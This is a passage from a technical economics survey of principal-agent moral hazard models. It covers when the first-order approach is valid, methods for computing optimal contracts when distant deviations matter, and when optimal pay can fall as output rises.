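In their leading numerical example, a manager has $50,000 of his own. His utility is the logarithm of the sum of his wealth and pay, and his cost of effort is proportional to the square of his effort. Output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the principal wants an effort that produces $100,000 on average. They measure the outside option by the reservation wage, the certain payment that would give the manager his outside utility if he did not have to work. The first-order approach fails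 at a reservation wage of −$1,000 and is valid at every positive one they plot, up to about $15,000.

A manager has a negative reservation wage when his alternatives are so poor that he would pay to hold a job that required no work. He can get more than his outside utility by taking the job he is offered and not working, so a contract that gives him only his outside utility cannot make him work.

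An earlier version of their paper, from July 2025, used a standard deviation of $20,000 and let the principal choose the effort as well. At a reservation wage of zero, the best contract induces an average output of $177,200 and pays nothing below a strike of $113,100. A manager who works as intended has less than a one in a thousand chance of falling below the strike, yet he is indifferent between working and giving up. In this example, the strike matters mainly to a manager who is considering not working, because below it he loses no further pay by producing even less. The first-order approach becomes valid once the reservation wage exceeds $600.

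They connect low outside utility with an employer who faces no competition and can impose very unfavourable terms, and high outside utility with competitive markets for productive workers. But for the usual distributions, their numerical thresholds are low enough that the worker need not be especially well off to meet them.

### Other distributions, and Student's t

Azevedo and Wolff examine 25 numerical specifications. Besides logarithmic utility, they use constant absolute and constant relative risk aversion, and their distributions include the exponential, gamma and Poisson. Except with Student's t distribution, the first-order approach again fails when outside utility is low and is valid when it is higher. Some of these examples violate the 2025 theorem's assumptions that output ranges over the whole real line and that utility has no upper limit. Exponential output, for example, cannot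 be negative. Azevedo and Wolff explain that such a limit matters little if it is far enough away.

The exception is Student's t distribution, for which Azevedo and Wolff report that the first-order approach often fails even when the reservation wage is high. Their interactive version of the example sets the scale σ at $20,000, the intended effort again at $100,000, and the tail parameter at 1.15, which produces very frequent extreme values. The reservation wage runs up to $100,000.

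We can see why by setting the tail parameter to 1, which gives the Cauchy distribution, and letting u(w) = 2√w. If the agent is well enough paid, the floor never applies, and his utility from pay is a constant plus 2μ times the score. At the intended effort a*, the average score is zero. If he reduces effort by δ, it falls to

−2δ/(δ² + 4σ²).

The zero-slope condition sets 2μ/(2σ²) equal to c′(a*). In thousands of dollars, σ is 20 and giving up entirely means δ = 100. Giving up lowers the agent's expected utility from pay by 13.8 c′(a*), but with a quadratic effort cost it saves him 50 c′(a*) in effort, so he gives up. If the noise were normal and the floor had no effect, giving up would lower his expected utility from pay by 100 c′(a*), and he would work.

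Higher pay does not help, because neither the agent's loss from giving up nor the saving depends on the outside utility. Under the Cauchy contract, the harshest penalty is for an output $20,000 below the intended mean. An output $100,000 below it has a score only about two-fifths as bad, so an agent who means to slack does better by slacking a lot. Azevedo and Wolff call the monotone likelihood ratio property critical for this reason.

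### Option-like pay

Their theorem matters for actual pay as well as for the choice of mathematical method, because contracts with a floor resemble those that many managers have. Azevedo and Wolff credit earlier and parallel work with parts of the finding that logarithmic utility and a linear score lead to a simple option. Holmström derived the contract for normal output in his 1978 thesis by assuming that the first-order approach was valid. Pierre Chaigneau, Alex Edmans and Daniel Gottlieb showed in 2022 that the contract is optimal in that case. Marcus Opp independently reached the piecewise linear form in a 2025 working paper on the search for linear contracts.

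Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb also developed sufficient conditions for the first-order approach when pay has a floor. Azevedo and Wolff instead make the approach's validity depend on the level of the agent's outside utility, which lets them include normally distributed output. Their result is consistent with the older view that general conditions are restrictive, because the older theorems placed no condition on outside utility.

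Pay above the strike price is a straight line only if relative risk aversion is 1. If the score is linear in output and the coefficient of relative risk aversion is r, the wage plus the agent's own wealth equals a linear function of output, with the whole function raised to the power 1/r. When r is below 1, the wage rises at an increasing rate. A package of options with different strike prices can approximate this curve. For example, an executive with 1,000 options at a strike price of $50 and another 1,000 at $60 gains $1,000 for each dollar the share price rises between $50 and $60, and $2,000 for each dollar it rises above $60.

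This partly answers Conlon, who expected the approach to fail under stock options. A single option can be compatible with the approach if the agent is paid well enough. The case for packages with rising slopes is weaker, because the September 2026 theorem does not cover coefficients below 1. Chade and Swinkels had studied high outside utility in a 2020 article on moral hazard with high stakes. According to Azevedo and Wolff, Chade and Swinkels started from square-root utility and showed that, if the relaxed contract induces the intended action there, it also does so for certain other utility functions once the outside utility is high enough. Their analysis does not extend to coefficients of 1 or more.

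### What "sufficiently high" leaves out

The theorem proves that a threshold for the agent's outside utility exists but gives no formula for it. To check whether her own agent's outside utility is high enough, a principal has to solve the relaxed problem and look for profitable deviations. Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm does this quickly in their examples.

The theorem also holds the intended action fixed while the outside utility rises. A principal who has to pay more will usually want to reconsider how much effort to ask for, and each action has its own threshold. In the example with exponential output, the approach is valid for an effort of 1 at an outside utility of zero, but this does not establish whether it is valid for an effort of 2. If she solves the relaxed problem over all actions at once, she needs to check only the action it selects, but the theorem does not guarantee that the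 approach is valid for that action.

Risk aversion is essential too. Azevedo and Wolff report counterexamples with a risk-neutral agent, and the earlier quota scheme is a simple one. A bonus of 12.78 for an output of at least 4 made the slope of the agent's payoff zero at an effort of 4.5, but left him 1.29 worse off than if he did nothing. If his outside utility is U0, the principal can add a salary of U0 + 1.29. The average payment is then U0 + 10.125, which equals his outside utility plus the cost of effort. No acceptable contract can cost less, so this one solves the relaxed problem. But the agent still gains 1.29 by taking the salary and doing nothing, however high U0 is.

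When U0 is at least 0.1, the version with a quota of 3.86, a bonus of 13.84 and a suitable salary costs the same on average, and it does make the agent work. With a risk-averse agent there would normally be only one cheapest contract, but here the two are equally good in the relaxed problem, so the principal cannot use it to choose between them.

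## Solving the problem when distant deviations matter

When the agent would not take the intended action under the relaxed contract, the principal needs a different contract. If she fixes the action she wants and compares it with only a few alternatives, she can find the contract by solving Grossman and Hart's convex program. When effort varies continuously, she must compare that action with infinitely many alternatives. Nearly all of these comparisons are redundant, but the few that matter are hard to find.

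### Mirrlees's no-jump constraints

Mirrlees kept the stationary condition and put some of the missing inequalities back. For an intended action a inside the agent's range, his program maximises the principal's profit subject to

U(a) ≥ U0,

U′(a) = 0,

U(a) ≥ U(â) for every â at which U′(â) = 0.

Each inequality of the last kind is a no-jump constraint, which ensures that the agent does not gain by jumping from a to the alternative â. The principal only needs to compare a with the other stationary points and the two ends of the agent's range, because the agent's best action must be one of these. The program assumes that U is smooth. In the bonus example from Jiang, the best action is at a kink, so the condition U′(a) = 0 would rule out the right answer.

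An example from Ke and Ryan, which appeared earlier as a case where the shortcut fails, is simple enough to solve in this way. The contract is a number z, the principal gets za − 2a², the agent gets −za − (a² − 1)², and the stationary condition is z = 4a(1 − a²). In the relaxed solution z = 3/2 and a = 1/2, but the agent would jump to about −1.15. Now add no-jump constraints against the actions −1 and 1. For any a above −1, the constraint against −1 simplifies to

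z ≤ −(a − 1)²(a + 1),

so z cannot be positive. But the stationary condition makes z positive whenever a is between 0 and 1, so the constraint rules out all these actions, including the relaxed solution. The constraint against 1 rules out the actions between −1 and 0 in the same way, and a = 0 violates both constraints. Only actions of at least 1 or at most −1 remain. The principal's payoff along the stationary curve is 2a² − 4a⁴, so the best she can do is −2, with z = 0 and a equal to 1 or −1.

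The principal needs both constraints. If she required only that the agent not prefer −1, the point z = −3/2, a = −1/2 would still be allowed. The agent gets −1.31 there, compared with −1.5 from choosing −1, but he would actually choose 1.15.

Choosing the actions 1 and −1 for the comparison required already knowing the solution, z = 0, because they are the agent's best responses to it. At z = 3/2, the stationary points are −1.15, 0.5 and 0.65. To write down the right constraints, the principal must know the agent's best responses to the optimal contract, but she can't find them without already having that contract. She could list the stationary points for every contract when the contract is a single number, but this is hardly feasible when it is a whole wage schedule.

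Ke (2012), in *A Max-min-max Approach for General Moral Hazard Problem*, notes that the principal would have to guess how many best responses the agent has and try each possibility, and that there may even be a continuum of them. Ke also notes that if the agent is indifferent at the optimum between a and r other actions, Mirrlees's program has r + 1 stationary conditions, r no-jump constraints and the participation constraint. The resulting Lagrange conditions have more unknowns than equations.

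Aloisio Araujo and Humberto Moreira shortened the list in 2001 for problems with a single kind of effort. They dropped the stationarity conditions for the alternatives, which hold automatically. If no action gives the agent more than a, and â gives him just as much, then â is also a maximum, so the slope there is zero. They also added the second-order condition U″(a) ≤ 0 for the intended action, which gave them as many equations as unknowns. But the principal still has to know which alternatives to include.

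### Searching for the alternative that is hardest to deter

Ke and Ryan avoid the circularity by letting the optimisation choose the alternative. Their method solves

max over a, min over â, max over w of the principal's expected profit,

subject to U(a) ≥ b and U(a) ≥ U(â),

where b is a lower limit on the agent's utility, at first equal to U0. We can read the line from the inside out. For an intended action a and one alternative â, the principal finds the best contract that gives the agent at least b and makes a at least as good for him as â. She does this for every â and takes the one that leaves her with the lowest profit. Finally, she picks the a for which this lowest profit is highest.

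The innermost problem is easy because it involves only two actions. It has a unique solution. If the principal is risk-neutral, any wage above the floor follows the earlier pay formula for a finite list of actions, with â as the only alternative action.

In the original problem, the principal chooses the contract before the agent considers his alternatives, so one contract has to deter all of them. Here she chooses the contract after learning which alternative it has to deter. This can only help her, so the method gives an upper bound on her true profit. The alternatives include actions arbitrarily close to a, and Ke and Ryan show that the bound is at least as tight as the one from the relaxed problem.

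In one of their examples, output is exponentially distributed with mean a, and the agent can choose any a from 0.1 to 0.5. He has u(w) = 2√w, an outside utility of 0 and an effort cost of 1 − (a − 1/2)², and wages cannot fall below 1/16. The marginal cost of effort is zero at 1/2, so a constant wage of 1/4 satisfies the stationary condition there. This wage solves the relaxed problem, with a predicted profit of 0.25. But the agent would choose 0.1 under this wage, and the principal would lose 0.15.

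To induce an effort of 1/2 while deterring a single alternative â, the principal has to pay an average wage of

1/4 + â(1 − â)(1/2 − â)²/4.

| Alternative deterred | Average wage at an effort of 0.5 | Effort the agent would choose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2500 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2536 | 0.165 |
| 0.146 | 0.2539 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2536 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2521 | 0.1 |

The alternative effort that is most expensive to deter is (2 − √2)/4, or about 0.146. The contract that deters it pays 0.12 at the lowest output and approaches 0.32 at high outputs. Under this contract, the agent is indifferent between efforts of 0.146 and 0.5 and would be worse off with any other effort. An effort of 0.5 is also the principal's best choice of a, and her profit is 0.246.

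To see why the most expensive alternative is the right one, suppose that the agent could do better than â by moving slightly away from it. An alternative a little further in that direction would then be more expensive to deter. The agent therefore can't gain by moving slightly away from the most expensive alternative, so if that alternative lies inside his range, it is a stationary point of his utility. In Mirrlees's program the principal has to impose this condition, but here it follows from the minimisation.

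When the first-order approach is valid, there may be no alternative action that is the most expensive to deter. In Holmström's repairman problem with an intended effort of 1/2, deterring a lower effort â adds â(1 − â)(1/2 + â)²/4 to the average wage. This amount rises towards 1/16 as â approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, because the alternative must differ from the intended effort. Dividing the inequality U(a) ≥ U(â) by a − â and letting â approach a gives a condition on the slope of U at a. The method then gives the same contract as the first-order approach.

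### When one comparison is enough

A contract that deters the most expensive alternative may not deter the others. Ke and Ryan prove that considering this one alternative is enough if output has the monotone likelihood ratio property and b is the utility the agent receives at the true optimum. They assume that effort is a single number in a bounded interval, that output is continuous with the same range under every action, and that the agent is risk averse, with utility separable in money and effort. They also assume that an optimal contract exists and differs from the first-best contract.

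Their intuition is that, for a given action, the principal and the agent want pay to move in opposite directions. The principal could gain from knowing the alternative in advance only by lowering the agent's utility further. If his utility is already at b, she cannot lower it further, and the order of the choices makes no difference.

The example with za − 2a² shows how the method can fail when b is too low. The agent's outside utility is −2, but he gets 0 at the true optimum. With b = −2, the method selects a = 0 and predicts a payoff of 0 for the principal, but the most she can get is −2. The agent prefers action 0 to action 1 only if z is at least 1, and to action −1 only if z is at most −1. The principal can meet either condition but not both, and the method checks only one at a time.

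Raising b to 0 corrects the error. Action 0 always gives the agent −1, so it is no longer acceptable. An action between 0 and 1 can give him at least 0 only if z is negative, but he would then prefer action 1. Among actions of 1 or more, the principal does best with a = 1 and z = 0, which gives her −2. The same argument applies to negative actions. This example lies outside the theorem because the contract is a single number, but the method still solves it.

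To find the right b in general, the principal solves the problem for a range of values and takes the smallest at which the predicted profit equals the profit she would actually get. With b at about −0.65 in the example, the method gives an action of about 0.9 and a predicted profit of −1.64, but the agent's actual response would leave her with −2.03. To compare the two profits, she must work out the agent's best responses to each candidate contract, which Ke and Ryan admit can be difficult.

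She can skip it if the optimal wage exceeds the floor by at least some fixed amount at every output, because U0 is then the right value of b. In the exponential example, the lowest wage of 0.12 is well above the floor of 0.0625. In practice, she can try b = U0 first and check whether the agent would follow the resulting contract. If he would, the contract achieves an upper bound on profit, so it is optimal.

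This check works even where the theorem does not apply. Araujo and Moreira used a program with 20 constraints to solve an example with two outcomes. In Ke and Ryan's version, the outcomes are worth 1 and 3/4, and the better one has probability a², where the agent's action a can be anything from −1 to 1. The agent has utility √w from a wage w, an outside utility of 0 and an effort cost of 2a²(1 − 2a² + 4a⁴/3). The solution to the relaxed problem has a = 0.798 and a predicted profit of 0.788, but under that contract the agent would choose a = 0 and the principal would get 0.69.

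In the max-min-max method, the hardest alternative to deter is a = 0, and one best action is √3/2, or about 0.866. The contract pays 1/4 after the good outcome and nothing after the bad one. (Ke and Ryan's text gives the wage as 1, but their formula gives 1/4.) The agent gets 0 from 0.866, −0.866 and 0, and less from any other action, so the contract is optimal. The principal's profit is 0.75, the same as if she paid nothing and asked for no effort, so she can't get the extra profit from effort that appeared in the relaxed problem.

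### Adding deviations one at a time

Azevedo and Wolff fix the intended action and use an algorithm to find which deviations need constraints. The algorithm first solves the relaxed problem and looks for the agent's best deviation under the resulting contract. If he would gain more than a small tolerance by deviating, the algorithm adds a no-jump constraint against that deviation and solves the problem again. It stops when no deviation gains him more than the tolerance. Such methods, which work with a short list of constraints and extend it as needed, are called active-set methods.

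In the exponential example, the relaxed contract is the constant wage of 0.25, and the agent's best deviation is to 0.1, which gains him 0.16. Adding a constraint against 0.1 raises the average wage to 0.2536, and his best deviation is then to 0.165, which gains him 0.008. Adding a second constraint, against 0.165, raises the average wage to 0.2539, and his best remaining deviation, to about 0.13, gains him 0.001. Each round omits some constraints, so its average wage is a lower bound on the true cost.

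The algorithm is fast because it does not search over wage schedules. With alternatives â₁, â₂ and so on, the wage at each output above the floor satisfies

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ f_a(x|a)/f(x|a) + Σ_i μ_i [1 − f(x|â_i)/f(x|a)],

so the computer has to find only a few multipliers. They maximise a concave function, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. Azevedo and Wolff report running times of 3 to 14 milliseconds. The algorithm often stops after one round, because the first-order approach is valid in so many of their examples.

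However, the procedure may never stop, because the agent can choose from a continuous range of actions and each new deviation may differ slightly from all those already on the list. As a fallback, Azevedo and Wolff solve the fixed-action convex program on a grid of outputs and actions. This takes 230 to 240 milliseconds, since the computer has to find the agent's utility from pay at every output on the grid. It guarantees a global optimum for the grid, but the agent may still prefer an action between the grid points.

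They compare the two methods in an example with 201 outputs and 200 actions on the grid. The methods give almost the same average wage and almost the same contracts in the middle of the output range, but the grid solution's wages are erratic in the tails. Outputs there are so unlikely that their wages hardly affect the cost or the agent's incentives. Very different wages therefore give almost the same result, and a principal can't learn anything from the grid solution's wages at extreme outputs.

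Both methods find the cheapest contract for a given action. To choose the action as well, the principal has to repeat the calculation for different actions and compare the profits.

### Certifying the agent's choice with polynomials

Renner and Schmedders (2015), in *A Polynomial Optimization Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, replace the agent's problem with a finite system of equations and inequalities. They require his expected utility to be a rational function of his action, meaning a ratio of two polynomials. This holds, for example, if there are finitely many outputs and both the probability of each output and the cost of effort are polynomials in effort.

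The intended action a is best for the agent if U(a) − U(t) is never negative for any action t. If U is a polynomial, so is this difference. A polynomial in one variable that is never negative can be written as a sum of squares of polynomials, and a similar result holds for polynomials on an interval. The principal can therefore look for suitable squares instead of checking every t.

Ke and Ryan's example with za − 2a² shows how this works. When z = 4a(1 − a²), the difference is

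U(a) − U(t) = (t² − a²)² + 2(a² − 1)(t − a)².

If a² is at least 1, both terms are nonnegative, so no alternative is better than a. If a² is less than 1, the agent gains by switching from a to −a or, when a is 0, by moving slightly away from it. The principal's two-level problem therefore reduces to the ordinary problem of maximising 2a² − 4a⁴ subject to a² ≥ 1. The maximum is again −2, and she did not have to name any alternative or find the right b.

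In larger problems, the coefficients of the squares become additional unknowns, and the computer solves for them together with the contract. The result is a nonlinear program, and an ordinary solver may find only a local optimum. Renner and Schmedders show how to solve it to global optimality if the principal's expected utility is a polynomial and the agent's is also a rational function of the wage. If expected utility is not rational, they first approximate it with a polynomial, so the solution is only approximate.

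They also extend the method to several kinds of effort. Renner explains in his doctoral thesis, *Applications of algebraic geometry in economics* (2013), that the replacement of the agent's problem is exact when the action is a single number. When the action has several dimensions, the replacement is only a relaxation, because some polynomials in several variables are never negative but are not sums of squares.

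*Discrete-time dynamic principal–agent models* (Renner and Schmedders, 2020) applies the approach to relationships that last many periods. Solving such a model means solving many one-period problems, for different levels of utility promised to the agent. Some economists solve the relaxed version of each problem and check afterwards that the agent would comply. Renner and Schmedders object that a wrong contract can pass this check, because the true optimum may not be among the stationary points of the relaxed problem, as in Mirrlees's example. The more problems there are to solve, the more likely this is to happen in at least one of them.

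### Linear programs over lotteries

Another approach, associated with the economists Roger Myerson and Edward Prescott, turns the whole problem into a linear program, including the choice of action. The principal uses a grid of actions, outputs and wages. She chooses π(a, x, w), the probability that she recommends action a, output is x and she pays w. These probabilities must add up to one, and they must respect the effect of effort on output:

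Σ_w π(a, x, w) = f(x|a) Σ_{x′,w} π(a, x′, w) for every a and x.

An agent whom she tells to choose a must not gain from choosing a′ instead:

Σ_{x,w} π(a, x, w) [u(w) − c(a)] ≥ Σ_{x,w} π(a, x, w) [f(x|a′)/f(x|a)] [u(w) − c(a′)].

The ratio f(x|a′)/f(x|a) adjusts the probability of each output for the agent's choosing a′ instead of a. All the constraints, including the participation constraint, are linear in π, and so is the principal's expected profit. A solver can therefore find a global optimum for the grid without assuming anything about concavity or likelihood ratios. The method also works when the agent's attitude to risk depends on his effort, because we can replace u(w) − c(a) with any function of w and a.

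The disadvantage is size. With 50 actions, 50 outputs and 100 wage levels, there are 250,000 probabilities to choose and 2,450 incentive constraints.

The solution may also involve real lotteries. In the standard model, the principal has no reason to randomise the wage for a given action and output, but she may gain by randomising over actions. In the earlier example, suppose the manager can choose only full effort or no effort, and high output is worth 120 more than low output. Full effort then adds 48 to the average value of output and raises the average wage from 100 to 148, so the owner is indifferent between the two effort levels.

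The owner could instead toss a coin after the manager has signed. On heads, the manager makes no effort and receives 121. On tails, the manager makes full effort and receives 144 after high output and 49 after low, an average of 125. The manager's expected utility is 11 on heads and 9 on tails, which averages to the 10 available elsewhere. On tails, full effort still gives the manager as much utility as no effort. The average wage is 123, compared with 124 if the owner used each of the two ordinary contracts half the time, so the coin toss raises expected profit by 1.

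Kadan and colleagues note that optimal schemes often require randomisation in the wider class of principal–agent problems they study. If a principal cannot use lotteries, perhaps because the agent could quit after a bad draw, the linear program still gives an upper bound on her profit from the contracts on her grid.

### A stationary condition that holds on one side

Bai and colleagues return to the stationary condition in their directional method, but use it only where it correctly describes the agent's behaviour. In Mirrlees's example, the agent jumps to the left hump once z exceeds 1. Adding the limits z ≤ 1 and a ≥ 0.5 to the relaxed problem gives the true optimum.

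For the general case, Bai and colleagues look for a direction in which to move the contract away from the optimum. After a small move, there must be exactly one stationary action near the intended one, and one of the agent's best responses must also be nearby. A best response inside the agent's range is always stationary, so the two must be the same action.

When several actions tie at the optimum, a suitable direction raises the agent's utility from the intended action relative to his utility from each of the others. Lowering z does this in Mirrlees's example because it lowers only the left hump. Bai and colleagues show that such a direction also exists in a large class of employment problems in which effort shifts probability from a bad distribution of output to a good one, even if the returns to effort are not diminishing.

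Kirkegaard's example with wages is of this kind. At the optimum, the agent is indifferent between an effort of 1/2 and no effort, and his utility from pay is 8/9 higher after the good outcome than after the bad one. If the principal widens this gap slightly, the agent strictly prefers to work, and the stationary condition correctly gives his effort. If she narrows it, he makes no effort.

Bai and colleagues then derive Lagrange conditions for the optimum, which require the additional assumption that the principal's payoff does not change to first order in some permitted direction. Mirrlees's example violates this assumption because the principal's loss rises at a rate of about 2 as z falls below 1. The constraint z ≤ 1 therefore needs its own multiplier, and the usual Lagrange conditions fail at the optimum.

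Bai and colleagues illustrate their result with a variant in which the contract consists of two numbers whose sum replaces z. The optimum in this variant satisfies the Lagrange conditions, with a multiplier of about 23.1, but it is not even a local optimum of the relaxed problem, because the principal could reduce her loss by moving along the stationary curve to actions the agent would not choose.

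The method describes an optimal contract without showing how to find one, because Bai and colleagues start from a contract and action they assume are optimal. To choose the direction, the principal must also know all of the agent's best responses to that contract. Bai and colleagues point out that existing algorithms can usually list these responses when the agent's payoff is a polynomial, but only for a given contract. In Mirrlees's example, the principal could not write down the limit z ≤ 1 without first discovering that the agent's choice jumps at z = 1.

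## The shape of optimal pay without the first-order approach

The pay formula with a single incentive multiplier leads to the general conclusions that pay should rise with output and should depend on every signal that is informative about effort. When the principal must also deter distant deviations, pay may fall over some range of outputs, and some informative signals may be worthless to her.

### One multiplier for each tempting alternative

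Suppose there are finitely many outputs x_i and actions, and the principal wants action a. As in Grossman and Hart's procedure, she chooses the agent's utility v_i from pay after each output and then pays h(v_i), the wage that gives this utility. Let λ be the multiplier on the participation constraint, and μ_k the multiplier on the requirement that a be at least as good for the agent as a_k. The terms of the Lagrangian that contain v_i are

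−f(x_i|a) h(v_i) + λ f(x_i|a) v_i + Σ_k μ_k [f(x_i|a) − f(x_i|a_k)] v_i.

Since h′(v_i) = 1/u′(w_i), setting the derivative to zero and dividing by f(x_i|a) gives the formula stated earlier for a finite list of actions,

1/u′(w_i) = λ + Σ_k μ_k [1 − f(x_i|a_k)/f(x_i|a)].

The agent must be indifferent between action *a* and any alternative with a positive multiplier. As Dean explains, each such alternative lowers pay at outputs that are more likely under it than under *a*, and raises pay at outputs that are less likely. The wage reflects the sum of these effects.

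The formula is the same as if the principal had to deter a single imaginary action, with a multiplier μ equal to the sum of the μ_k. This action's output distribution is a mixture of the alternatives' distributions, with weights μ_k/μ. Pay therefore rises with output only if higher output is stronger evidence that the agent chose a rather than this imaginary action. The monotone likelihood ratio property does not guarantee this, because it applies to pairs of actions and the mixture may include efforts both below and above a.

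### How pay can fall as output rises

Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, a principal deters lower effort than she wants by making pay rise with output, and deters higher effort by making pay fall with output. If she wants moderate effort, she may have to deter both, since a contract that deters laziness can lead the agent to work harder than she wants to pay for.

Grossman and Hart illustrated this with an example, which Monahan and Vemuri re-examined in *Monotonicity of Second-Best Optimal Contracts* (1987). In it, the agent's utility from a wage w is the cube root of 3w, and his outside utility is 0.464.

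| | Low output | Middle output | High output | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with low effort | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Probability with medium effort | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.449 |
| Probability with high effort | 1/12 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.772 |
| Cheapest wages for medium effort | 0 | 0.94 | 0.77 | |

The multipliers are λ = 1.25, with 2 on the low-effort constraint and 1 on the high-effort constraint, so 1/u′ is 0 at low output, 2 at middle output and 1.75 at high output. Middle output is less likely under low or high effort than under medium effort, so both constraints raise pay there. High output is strong evidence against low effort, but the high-effort constraint lowers the pay for it because it is twice as likely under high effort as under medium.

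Monahan and Vemuri noticed that the principal would never choose medium effort in this example. Moving from low to medium effort raises the average wage by 0.538, and moving from medium to high raises it by only another 0.172. Yet the second step adds at least three-quarters as much to average output as the first, whatever the outputs are worth. So if medium effort is better for her than low, high effort is better still. They proved that with three outputs and the monotone likelihood ratio property, pay rises with output under the contract the principal would select, and thought the same was probably true for any finite number of outputs.

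It is not true for four. Let u(w) = √w and let the outside utility be 19.

| | Output 300 | Output 515 | Output 516 | Output 517 | Cost of effort | Average wage | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 361 | 57.6 |
| Medium effort | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 403.5 | 58.5 |
| High effort | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.3 | 415.0 | 58.0 |
| Wages for medium effort | 289 | 441 | 400 | 484 | | | |

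Medium effort gives the principal the highest profit. The wage drops from 441 to 400 as output rises from 515 to 516, even though the likelihood ratios never fall as output rises. Each of these outputs is as likely under low effort as under medium effort, so neither is evidence against low effort. An output of 515 is less likely under high effort than under medium effort, so the principal pays more for it. Small changes to the probabilities would make every likelihood ratio strictly increasing without removing the drop in pay.

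### What Grossman and Hart showed about the form of pay

Dean lists Grossman and Hart's general results. Pay cannot always fall as output rises, and neither can the principal's profit after paying the wage. There must also be some pair of outputs where the agent earns more at the higher one and the principal keeps at least as much.

The pay formula leads to a short proof. When the agent is indifferent between a and a_k, the principal could offer the same contract and ask for a_k instead. Since she prefers a, her average profit under this contract must be at least as high with a as with a_k. Multiplying each of these inequalities by μ_k and adding them up gives

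Σ_i f(x_i|a) (x_i − w_i) [1/u′(w_i) − λ] ≥ 0.

Because λ is the average of 1/u′(w_i), the left-hand side is the covariance between the principal's profit and 1/u′(w), and 1/u′(w) rises with the wage. This covariance would be negative if profit were lower whenever pay was higher. So, unless pay is constant, there are two outputs where the one with the higher wage also gives the principal at least as much profit. Since output is the sum of wage and profit, the one with the higher wage is also the higher output.

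With only two outputs, this result implies that the contract must pay the agent a base wage plus a share s of the extra output, where s is above 0 and at most 1. In the earlier example with three efforts, a success was worth 200 more than a failure and earned the agent 160 more, so s was 0.8.

To ensure that pay rises with more than two outputs, it is enough that the monotone likelihood ratio property holds and that only lower efforts have positive multipliers. This is always so when the principal wants the highest effort. For other efforts, Grossman and Hart added convexity of the distribution function, with effort measured by its cost. Dean proves that this works by first ignoring all efforts above a. The cheapest contract then rises with output and leaves the agent indifferent between a and some lower effort a_l. Suppose that he would prefer a higher effort a_k under this contract. Choose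 the weight γ for which

c(a) = γ c(a_k) + (1 − γ) c(a_l).

By convexity, a makes high outputs at least as likely as this mixture of a_k and a_l, and it gives the agent the same disutility. Since pay rises with output, he likes a at least as much as the mixture. But the mixture combines an action he likes as much as a with one he likes more, so he must also prefer the mixture to a, which is a contradiction.

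The four-output example violates convexity. Output is 515 or less with probability 0.5 under medium effort, but with probability 0.47 under a mixture of low and high effort with the same average cost.

### A continuum of outputs

Ke and Ryan attribute falling pay to the limited flexibility of a contract when output can take only finitely many values. They state a theorem that, if output can take any value in an interval, the monotone likelihood ratio property is enough to make pay rise with output, even when the first-order approach fails. The theorem uses the same assumptions about effort, output and the agent's utility as their max-min-max method. It also requires that the density of output change smoothly with effort and that the floor on pay be too low to attract the agent by itself. Finally, the intended action must have an optimal contract that gives the agent exactly his outside utility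 and leaves him indifferent between that action and at least one other.

Their proof keeps a single no-jump constraint, against the lowest effort that the agent likes as much as a. If the principal is risk-neutral, then wherever the wage is above the floor, it follows the pay formula with that effort as the only alternative and a positive multiplier, so pay rises with output. In their exponential example from the last section, the only other effort the agent likes as much as a is lower, and pay rises with output even though the first-order approach fails.

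The theorem does not hold as generally as they state it, because a principal may need to deter a lower and a higher effort at once even with a continuum of outputs. Let output lie between 0 and 1, with density 3/2 − x under low effort, 1 under medium effort and 1/2 + 3x²/2 under high effort. The costs of effort are 0, 1/12 and 11/60, the agent has u(w) = √w, and his outside utility is 119/12. The cheapest contract for medium effort is

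w(x) = (9 + 4x − 3x²)².

The contract satisfies the pay formula with λ = 20 and multipliers of 8 on low effort and 4 on high effort, and the agent is indifferent among all three effort levels. Because the problem is convex, no other contract is as cheap. The wage rises from 81 to about 107 at an output of 2/3, then falls to 100. If the principal deterred only low effort, the agent would choose high effort. We can fill the gaps between the three effort levels with mixtures of the neighbouring densities, in smoothly changing proportions, and mix the effort costs in the same way. This satisfies Ke and Ryan's assumptions and leaves the cheapest contract unchanged, because a mixture is never better for the agent than the best of its components.

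Another of their examples shows how a sales quota can be optimal for a risk-averse agent, whereas Paul Oyer's argument for quotas assumed risk neutrality. The agent chooses an effort a between 1/2 and 1. Output is always at least a, and it reaches 1 with probability a². His utility from a wage w is 2√w, effort lowers his utility by 3a, and his outside utility is −1. The principal wants an effort of 1 and pays a bonus of 1 if output is at least 1 and nothing otherwise. The agent's expected utility is then 2a² − 3a, which equals his outside utility of −1 at both ends of his range and is lower in between. He is therefore willing to choose an effort of 1, and the average wage of 1 is no more than the principal would pay if she could observe effort. The zero-slope condition would select an effort of 3/4, which gives the agent his lowest expected utility.

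### Noise and the cost of hidden action

Grossman and Hart also studied what makes an incentive problem serious. One cause is noise in the principal's information, and its effect does not depend on which deviations tempt the agent. Suppose a clerk sometimes records a success as a failure, or a failure as a success, with odds that do not depend on effort. If pay depends on the clerk's records, the agent faces a gamble after each true result. A principal who saw the true results could replace each gamble with the certain wage that gives the agent the same utility. The agent's utility from every action would stay the same, and the average wage would fall because he is risk averse.

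In the example with three efforts, hidden action adds 7.11 to the average wage for high effort. If the clerk gets one result in ten wrong, the chance of a recorded success is 0.74 under high effort and 0.26 under low effort. The gap in utility between a recorded success and a recorded failure then has to widen from 6.67 to 8.33, and the addition to the average wage rises to 13.36.

### The informativeness principle

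Better information may also come from a second signal s, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström and Steven Shavell showed independently in 1979 when such a signal is worth using. If the first-order approach is valid, the pay formula becomes

1/u′(w(x, s)) = λ + μ f_a(x, s|a)/f(x, s|a).

If the score on the right depends only on x, the best wage ignores s. This happens when a small change in effort does not affect the distribution of s for any given output. If the score varies with s, a wage that ignores s cannot satisfy the formula, so the principal can do better by using the signal. This result, the informativeness principle, applies however noisy the signal is.

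Stole uses the principle to explain deductibles in accident insurance. Suppose careful driving lowers the probability p(a) of an accident but does not affect the size of the loss. The score is p′(a)/p(a) after an accident of any size and −p′(a)/(1 − p(a)) if there is none. The driver's final income should therefore depend only on whether an accident happened, which the insurer can arrange by covering the loss minus a fixed deductible.

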